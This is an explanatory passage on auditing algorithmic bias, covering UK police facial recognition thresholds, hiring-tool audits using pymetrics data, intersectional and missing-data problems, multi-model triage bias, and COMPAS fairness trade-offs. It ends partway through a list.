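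The laboratory next measured false positives for the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, against about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 of the volunteers from 2022 and about 180,000 custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this test database and 3,914 for people who were not. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that wrongly return at least one person above the threshold.

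| Threshold | Correct matches found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

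Every row uses the same algorithm, which tends to give higher similarity scores to photographs of two different Black women than to photographs of two different white men. At a threshold of 0.90, no false match scores high enough to count, so the error rates don't show this difference. As the threshold falls, false matches become common for Black women before they do for white men. In 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, police would get a false match in about 12 searches at 0.85 and 716 at 0.70. For white men, the numbers would be about 0 and 84.

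Whether the disparity grows or shrinks also depends on the measure. When the match threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap in false match rates between Black and white women grows from about 10 percentage points to 57, but the ratio falls from about 99 to 5. The larger ratio depends on very few errors, since the 0.04% rate for all white volunteers at 0.80 probably represents a single false match. The rate for Black women is clearly higher, even with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

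Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the disparity in false positives but creates one in missed matches. At that threshold, the algorithm finds 97.9% of Asian people who are in the database, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. The rate for Black men is 83%. A missed match does little harm to the person police are looking for, but it may leave a victim's case unsolved.

In a retrospective search, a false positive could lead police to investigate someone in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the searched image. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would be the top false candidate if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of these candidates, compared with 69% of arrests. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and Black women 9%, compared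 with 1%. The laboratory pointed out that whom police search for can affect the candidates more than the algorithm does, but in this example the algorithm still greatly reduces white men's share of false candidates.

These rates do not apply directly to real searches. The national database has about a hundred times as many photographs as the test, which gives the algorithm more chances to find a lookalike. Police images are also often of lower quality than the volunteers' photographs.

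### What police and the Home Office did

The Home Office published the results in December 2025 and described the problem as limited to certain circumstances. It said trained staff check every match and had received new reminders of the guidance. It had also bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year, since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Neither the council nor the Home Office would reveal the current threshold, so outsiders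 can't tell which row of the table is closest to actual practice.

Many of the lost leads may have been false. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 reduced correct matches by only 2.4 percentage points. But blurred CCTV images tend to produce lower scores, so a higher threshold may remove many more correct matches in real searches. The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how much useful information police lost. To measure that, police would have to record which potential matches were the right person.

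The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known either. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO was also auditing individual forces. Essex Police had paused live facial recognition before its audit, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In August 2026 the ICO called for clear senior oversight of staff who use the technology, after finding that data protection compliance was mixed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

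Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes a different kind of disparity. In two studies, the software used in Essex was better at correctly recognising Black men than any other group. The difference was statistically significant in a Cambridge study but not in one by the National Physical Laboratory. If the difference is real, a Black man on the watchlist is more likely to be correctly recognised, and therefore stopped, than a white man on it.

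### The replacement algorithm

The laboratory tested the replacement, made by Idemia, on the same volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm made no errors at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 (Idemia uses a different scale), because the highest score for two different people was 3,051 and the lowest for two photographs of the same person was 3,981.

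Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test supports a narrower claim, because zero false positives in 3,914 searches would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, even if all the searches were independent. In a database a hundred times larger, that rate could rise to nearly 8%. The real rate may be far lower, but a test of this size cannot rule out a disparity in the errors a larger database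 would produce.

Forces will be able to adopt the new algorithm from 2027. The Home Office plans a law requiring police technology to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. It also plans a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. A test would protect people better if forces also had to publish the threshold they use, because an algorithm that passes at one threshold may fail at another.

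### Watchlists, cameras and officers

The makeup of a watchlist affects who gets a false alert. Mansfield estimated false alert rates for two imaginary watchlists. With 10,000 people in the same demographic mix as London arrests and a threshold of 0.56, the software would wrongly flag about 1 in 1,000 Black men and 1 in 5,800 white men. With 1,000 people in the same mix as South Wales arrests, the order reversed, to 1 in 84,000 Black men and 1 in 32,000 white men. These estimates are based on few errors. White men had the higher rate on the second list because the software tends to mistake people for others of their own ethnicity and sex, so a watchlist made up mostly of white men creates more chances to mismatch white men.

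Software with equal error rates can still burden one group more if police put cameras mostly in certain areas. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 in 6,000 people of every group, and police scan 600,000 people in one area. That will produce about 100 false alerts. If 40% of the people in the area are Black, about 40 of those alerts will affect Black people, compared with about 4 if 4% are.

By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. In a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces and reported one false alert. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the force had not released its full evaluation. The number of false alerts is impressively low, but error rates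 can't be compared between groups using a single case.

Officers can also photograph someone in the street and search for that person's face immediately. In Mansfield's test of this use, NeoFace made no mistakes for any group when the person was in the database. Ethnic minority people were 24% of those whom South Wales officers chose to scan this way in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. They were about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. The force scanned only 271 people this way, and the figures don't show whether officers had good reason in each case. But no test of the software could have found this disparity, because it arose before the software compared any faces.

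The laboratory also did not test what officers do with a match. The Home Office relied on officers' checks to keep the database's bias from influencing investigations, but the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on matches that they acted inappropriately.

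By November 2025, police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. A false match can harm an innocent person even without an arrest. Live cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

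## What can a passing result hide?

The police algorithm made almost no false matches at one threshold but more at another. Even with a fixed threshold and correct arithmetic, a tool that disadvantages a group can pass an audit if the auditor combines results from different jobs, checks race and sex separately but not in combination, doesn't know the race or sex of many applicants, or tests only one part of a larger system.

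### Combining different jobs

In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers, Bommasani and colleagues imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 200 white and 200 Black people apply for each job.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
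|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 for white applicants |
| Finance job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs combined | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and both gaps are statistically significant. The combined figures show no gap, even though Black applicants for the finance job are at a disadvantage.

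Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants from every group for one job and 20% for another. If 300 white and 100 Black people apply for the first job, and 100 white and 300 Black people apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 50% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. An auditor who saw only those rates would suspect the tool of treating the groups differently, but the gap arises because more of the Black applicants applied for the job with the lower selection rate.

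Pooling hid real disparities in the pymetrics records. From December 2018 to December 2022, 156 employers used pymetrics games to screen applicants for 1,746 positions. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the employer's current employees played the games from how random people in the pymetrics database played them. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The employer was likely to reject the rest without anyone considering them.

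Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results, which showed no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled the data, but they did find disparities that large when they separately tested the positions that had at least 30 applicants of known race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group, before correction | After correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (after correction) |
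|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The affected positions account for a much larger share of Black applicants' applications (26%) than of all positions because they attracted many Black applicants. The 26% is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI describes it as a share of Black applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of these positions. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

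To apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction used in the table, the auditor calculates a p-value for each position, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With five positions and a 5% limit on false alarms, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and flags that position and every position before it in the list. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60, the auditor flags the first three positions. Without the correction, the fourth would also count as significant.

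The corrected figures are better for judging how common the problem is across the vendor's clients. But a regulator investigating a single employer may look at only one position, so Bommasani and colleagues consider the uncorrected figures potentially just as relevant to enforcement.

Pooling probably hid the large disparities by diluting them with the many small ones. Disparities in opposite directions probably cancelled out only a little, because before correction 136 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and only 17 had adverse impact on white applicants. Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the problem. Before correction, 31% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but the impact ratio for that group of occupations was 0.81. The combined ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants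 and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors test each position separately. They point out that New York's official example of an audit using a vendor's data seems to merge all positions and employers. But separate tests need more data. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough applicants of known race for a test of adverse impact on Black people, so the others neither passed nor failed.

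The results come from one vendor, pymetrics, whose games differ from tools that read CVs, and the records end in 2022. The researchers also applied a US legal standard to applicants from around the world. Only about a third of those who gave a country lived in the United States, and the most common city was London. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done each job well, so they couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have worked equally well for the employer. The disparities are still striking because pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model before using it, and an earlier company-funded audit had confirmed this for seven of them.

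### People who are rejected everywhere

An auditor who tests each job separately may overlook people whom every employer rejects. Suppose two employers have the same applicants and each rejects half of them. If the two decisions are independent, a quarter of applicants are rejected by both employers. If both employers use the same model, half are rejected by both. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios can be identical in the two cases.

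Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the average rate, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. They found that, no matter how many positions people applied to, more were rejected from all of them than chance would explain. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Few people applied to that many, so this is only about 20 people, while the 10% who applied to four and got no recommendation number more than 3,500.

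The researchers found no such excess in data from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with fictitious applications to 108 large companies, which didn't all use the same vendor. This suggests that sharing a vendor makes rejections overlap more, though the two datasets differ in other ways. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and recorded employers' callbacks, not a tool's recommendations.

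Some pymetrics applicants might have been unsuited to every job they tried. To find out whether they would have been accepted for other jobs, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so by this measure nobody was unsuited to every job. But people usually apply within one field or place. When the researchers limited the simulation to models that people with overlapping applications had encountered, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

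### Race and sex together

A tool can also pass separate tests for race and sex while disadvantaging an intersectional group, which is one defined by two or more characteristics. In the following example, the tool recommends half the people in every group except Black women.

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.00 |
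| Black | 200 | 86 | 43% | 0.86 |
| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 236 | 47.2% | 0.94 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

Black women's selection rate is 14 percentage points below everyone else's. They make up half of the Black applicants, so the gap by race is only 7 points. They are a fifth of the women, so the gap by sex is only 2.8 points. Neither gap is statistically significant, but the gap between Black women and white men is (z ≈ 2.5). Gender Shades, the audit of software that guessed people's gender, measured error rates for darker-skinned women separately and similarly found that they were the highest.

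Splitting the data further soon leaves too few people to test. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are Black. If half of those are women, there are 50 Black women. If a fifth of these women are over 50 years old and one in ten of that older group is disabled, the groups shrink to 10 and then to one. The minimum of 30 applicants in the pymetrics analysis applied to all races together, but even 30 people in a single group would be too few to detect most disparities.

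In the pymetrics records, an audit of sex alone would have found very little. After correction, only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and the corresponding figure for Black men was 35.4%. Both are well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole.

This does not show that the models penalised Black women in particular. Black women had a slightly higher pooled selection rate than Black men (53% versus 52%), and Bommasani and colleagues found similar racial disparities for both sexes. Part of the increase probably comes from using the group with the highest selection rate as the comparison. With more and smaller groups, one is more likely to have an unusually high rate by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio.

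### When an applicant's race is unknown

In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. Some people may have chosen not to answer, but employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they couldn't count applicants of unknown race or test positions with too few known cases.

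The simplest way to get the data is to ask applicants, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 white applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70. The employer then sends out an optional survey. In both groups, 60% of the successful applicants reply. Among the rejected applicants, 60% of white applicants reply but only 40% of Black applicants do, perhaps because more of them distrust the employer. The auditor now has records of 60 successes among 120 white applicants and 42 among 94 Black applicants, so the ratio rises to 0.89 and the tool passes.

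Asking everyone before the decision would prevent the outcome from affecting who replies, though some might fear that the employer would use their answers against them. If people's reasons for not replying are unrelated to the outcome, missing answers make the audit less precise but do not bias it.

Another option is to infer race from names, which tends to hide disparities because it puts some people in the wrong group. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 800 white applicants and 75 of 200 Black applicants, so the true ratio of selection rates is 0.75. Software then labels 40 of the white applicants as Black and 40 of the Black applicants as white. If its mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected, the apparent selection rates are 49.4% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.81. The tool passes the four-fifths rule because of the labelling errors.

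An auditor who knew how often the software made each mistake could correct for the mistakes and recover the true rates. But this correction can fail if the tool itself responds to names, because the software's mistakes are then related to the tool's decisions. For example, the tool may mark down only the Black applicants with distinctively Black names, whom the software labels correctly. The audit would then exaggerate the disparity for Black applicants as a whole.

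A postcode shows only the racial make-up of an area. If 30% of an area's residents are Black, an auditor might give each applicant from there a 30% probability of being Black, but the people who apply for a particular job may not resemble their neighbours. This method can also miss bias within areas. If a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants in every area, and the racial mix of applicants is the same everywhere, the overall selection rate would also be the same everywhere, so the auditor would see no relationship between estimated race and selection.

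An auditor can also recruit volunteers who state their race and sex, as the laboratory that tested police facial recognition did. The auditor can then choose how many people to test from each group, including small groups. But the volunteers may not resemble real applicants. If a tool marks down people with career gaps and the volunteers are all students, the auditor will not find that the tool disadvantages women who have taken time off to raise children.

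### The ICO's audits of recruitment tools

From August 2023 to May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, with their consent. Its auditors reviewed documents and interviewed staff to check whether the companies complied with data protection law. They did not measure selection rates themselves, so these were compliance audits more than bias audits, but the auditors learned a good deal about how the companies tested for bias.

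Many of the companies in the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) used the four-fifths rule as a minimum standard. Several calculated their results using gender and ethnicity predicted usually from candidates' names, and sometimes from other parts of the application. They could distinguish only broad ethnic categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and generally couldn't show that the inferred data was accurate enough to detect bias. The ICO concluded that there was a significant risk of bias going unnoticed, and that very few of the companies had properly assessed that risk.

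One company inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity. It let recruiters filter search results by those characteristics, which the ICO thought unlikely to be fair, but did not use the data to look for bias. An outside organisation tested the company's tool for adverse impact only on artificial data, so a buyer could have heard that the tool had passed an external bias test without learning anything about how it treated real candidates.

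UK data protection law allows companies to use ethnicity data to test for bias if they meet certain conditions. They need a lawful basis, as for any personal data, and must meet an additional condition because ethnicity is special category data, which has extra legal protection. They must also tell candidates what they are doing, and the data must be accurate enough for the purpose. The same rules apply when a company infers a candidate's ethnicity. The companies did not always treat inferred ethnicity as special category data, and candidates often didn't know it was being inferred. The ICO states that inferred data will not be accurate enough for bias monitoring and so will not comply with the law.

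The law also restricts the reuse of data. An employer may already have reliable records of its new employees' ethnicity for equality monitoring, but the ICO considers that using them to test a recruitment tool is unlikely to comply with the law unless the employer has an appropriate lawful basis. The records would also be of limited use because they leave out rejected applicants, who must be counted to calculate a selection rate.

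Instead, the ICO suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process. This gives more accurate data about the people who reply, but it has the weakness described above, since applicants may know by then whether they have been rejected. The regulator's strict view of inferred data protects candidates from secret profiling, but it may also leave a company that gets few replies with too little data to test for bias.

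The ICO made 296 recommendations across all the audits. The companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. The ICO later followed up with the companies that had serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had begun to make the changes.

### Passing parts and failing wholes

Employers often use several tools in sequence, and small disparities multiply. Suppose 400 white and 400 Black people apply for a job. A CV screener passes 200 of the white applicants and 170 of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.85. A tool that scores video interviews then passes 100 of those white applicants and 72 of those Black applicants, also a ratio of 0.85. Each tool meets the four-fifths rule, but over the whole process 25% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants succeed, a ratio of 0.72.

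Systems made of several language models can be harder to audit because the models influence one another. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied teams of models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. The researchers took 120 cases from real hospital records and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's race. In each team, five copies of a model assessed the patient separately and then revised their answers over two rounds of discussion. A final step turned those answers into one decision on a five-level urgency scale. The researchers tested five models and four patterns of communication, such as a chain in which each copy reads only the previous copy's answer.

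In all 20 combinations, the average decision was more urgent for the Black version of the patient than for the white version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. The largest gap is equivalent to moving about 7 in every 100 patients up one level because of their race.

The individual models already had this tendency, so a paired-input test of each model would have detected it, but other common checks would have missed it. The models' decisions were about equally accurate for both versions when compared with the hospital's records. A reviewer who read only one version of each case would have had little reason to suspect bias. Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed between the Black and white versions mentioned race.

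Discussion did not reliably reduce the bias. Between the models' first answers and the final decision, the gap grew in 12 of the 20 combinations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. Many of these changes were tiny, and every combination used the same 120 cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that teams preserve their members' bias than that they amplify it.

When the researchers removed every mention of race from only the last step's input, or told only that step to be fair, the gap changed by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because the earlier answers already contained the disparity. Hiding race from all the models necessarily eliminated the gap, because the two versions of each case became identical. In real records, other details could still act as proxies for race.

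The results for sex are closer to a bias that arises only when models work together. The models showed no sex disparity on their own. But in teams that communicated through a central member, the first round of discussion changed the gap between male and female patients in recommendations for scans in ten cases, each time in favour of male patients. This is weak evidence of harm, because the teams' final decisions showed no sex disparity and the researchers had examined many kinds of decision and team.

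Wang and colleagues recommend running the whole system on each version of a case and comparing the final decisions. That would be the right test for a buyer, even if the supplier had already tested every model in the system.

### Do recruiters follow biased recommendations?

A recruiter who makes the final choice is also part of the system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some chose without help, while others saw recommendations from one of two models. The first used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the second, a "fair" model, ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the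 first model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its recommendations to suit their own preferences. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. An audit could correctly find that such a tool does not use nationality even though the employer's decisions still depend on nationality.

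A biased tool can also influence people who would otherwise treat groups equally. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment with 528 people and a simulated language model. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men whose names and membership of student or community groups signalled their race. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated model favoured one racial group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time.

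Participants tended to follow the model's recommendations whether these matched racial stereotypes or contradicted them, which suggests that the model influenced their choices, not just their own prejudices. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing made people 13% more likely to select candidates who went against the stereotype. The choices were hypothetical and participants had little time, so recruiters who have to work with the people they choose might be more careful.

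There is some evidence that recruiters can reduce a tool's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, software matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the software's, and more deliberation by people led to fairer results. Recruiters can also copy a tool's bias or add their own.

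More than 30 employers voluntarily told the ICO how they use automation for its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026), and the regulator concluded that many were probably letting software make some decisions without meaningful human review. In those cases, an audit of the tool's outputs is also an audit of the decisions. Where people do review decisions, the ICO expects employers to give every candidate at that stage the same level of review. If recruiters review only some rejections, an auditor would need to compare whose rejections are reviewed as well as who passes.

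## Does a measured disparity show unfair or unlawful bias?

An auditor can measure a disparity correctly and still not know whether it is unfair. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60% of applicants with no career gap and 30% of those with one, regardless of sex. If two thirds of the men but only one third of the women have no gap, the tool recommends 50% of men and 40% of women. Two people could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the tool is biased, because one thinks a career gap is a good reason to reject an applicant and the other thinks the rule penalises mothers.

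*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on someone's group after accounting for legitimate features, such as education. Here the test would find no disparity if the auditor classed career gaps as legitimate, and a 10-point disparity if not. UK guidance leaves open whether some bias is acceptable, so the standard has to come from ethics, the law or the organisation's own aims.

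### The dispute over COMPAS

Courts in parts of the United States use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

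Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had their figures right. They were using different standards, and Chouldechova proved that COMPAS could not have met both. The reason is that the two groups had different base rates, meaning the share of people who really are positive. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If p is a group's base rate, then:

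False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The formula can be derived by counting people. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, with 80% precision and a 20% false negative rate in both.

| | Group with a base rate of 50% | Group with a base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk (80%) | 400 | 240 |
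| People wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 60 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 700 ≈ 8.6% |

At 80% precision, one high-risk label is wrong for every four that are correct. The group with the higher base rate has more correct labels, so it also has more wrong ones, and these are spread over fewer non-reoffenders. A non-reoffender in that group is therefore more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as one in the other group.

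The tool's developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% by wrongly labelling 140 of its members high-risk instead of 60. Only 240 of the group's 380 high-risk labels would then be correct, so precision would fall to 63%. The three measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positives. Otherwise at least one measure must differ between groups, and the formula does not show which one it should be.

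Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. A group's average score then equals its base rate. Suppose that reoffenders also have the same average score in both groups, m₁, and that everyone else has the same average, m₀. In each group:

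p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

If the base rates differ, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every reoffender must have scored 1 and everyone else 0, which is more accurate than any real tool.

Adding more measures to the audit does not solve the problem. Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a tool can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, even when base rates are equal. Their notion of fairness is very strict, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as unfair. If one group of applicants cycled to work more often than another, some criterion would detect that. The theorem implies that passing a list of tests doesn't prove a tool is fair, but it doesn't show that every tool is unfair in a sense people should care about.

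### How serious is the conflict?

Some researchers reply that the measures don't need to be exactly equal across groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed each measure to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. They found many combinations of precision and error rates that meet this looser standard on all three measures, even when base rates differ by as much as 20 points.

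For example, with base rates of 50% and 30%, a tool could have the following results:

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 85% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 13.2% | 8.6% |

Every difference is within 5 points, but people in the first group who will not reoffend are still about one and a half times as likely to get a high-risk label. Keeping the differences within 5 points therefore resolves the conflict only if 5 points is a reasonable tolerance.

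Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. In New York employment data, where base rates by race ranged from 42% to 50%, they could satisfy all three measures however many people they selected. In results from a Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, they found no selection that satisfied all three. They chose people whose outcomes they already knew, so the experiment shows where a fair selection exists but doesn't show that a tool could find it in advance.

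Another reply is that most of the measures are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven and argues that only calibration might be a requirement, because a perfectly fair algorithm could violate all the others. In a simplified version of Hedden's coin-flip example, each person has a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above half. In group A, half the coins have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In group B, the chances are 60% and 40%. Half of all flips land heads in each group, but the false positive rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. The algorithm does not use group membership, and no other method could predict better.

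The example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness. Hedden accepts that they may still be some evidence of it, and an auditor could reasonably treat them that way. A real tool may predict less accurately for one group because the developer collected poor data about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. A bank can often collect more data on women, whereas nobody could improve the predictions about the coins.

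Calibration has critics too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for Black and white people does not really mean the same thing for everyone, because unless it is perfect, it will be miscalibrated for some of the other groups they belong to. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that miscalibration is unfair in some contexts but not in others, so an argument based on one example does not carry over to the next.

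The most important context is what happens to the people the tool labels. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people labeled high-risk a longer sentence. If the label adds 10 months, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2 extra months in the group with a 20% false positive rate and about 0.9 extra months in the group with an 8.6% rate. If the label instead brings help finding work, a false positive does much less harm, and an auditor might worry more about the people the tool misses.

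DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes how the Open University chose fairness measures for a system that predicts which students need support. The team considered how serious each kind of error was, and that students from under-represented groups already get worse results. It chose equal opportunity, which compares how often the system correctly identifies people in each group, and the difference in selection rates. Another university could reasonably choose different measures, but it would have to explain why.

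### Predicting the wrong thing

Precision and error rates compare a tool's predictions with a record of the truth. If that record is biased, a tool can do well on these measures and still be unfair. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. They studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th.

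The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But hospitals and insurers spend an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

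Most of the audits described so far would have missed this:

- A paired-input test that changed only the patient's race would have found no effect, because race was not one of the inputs.
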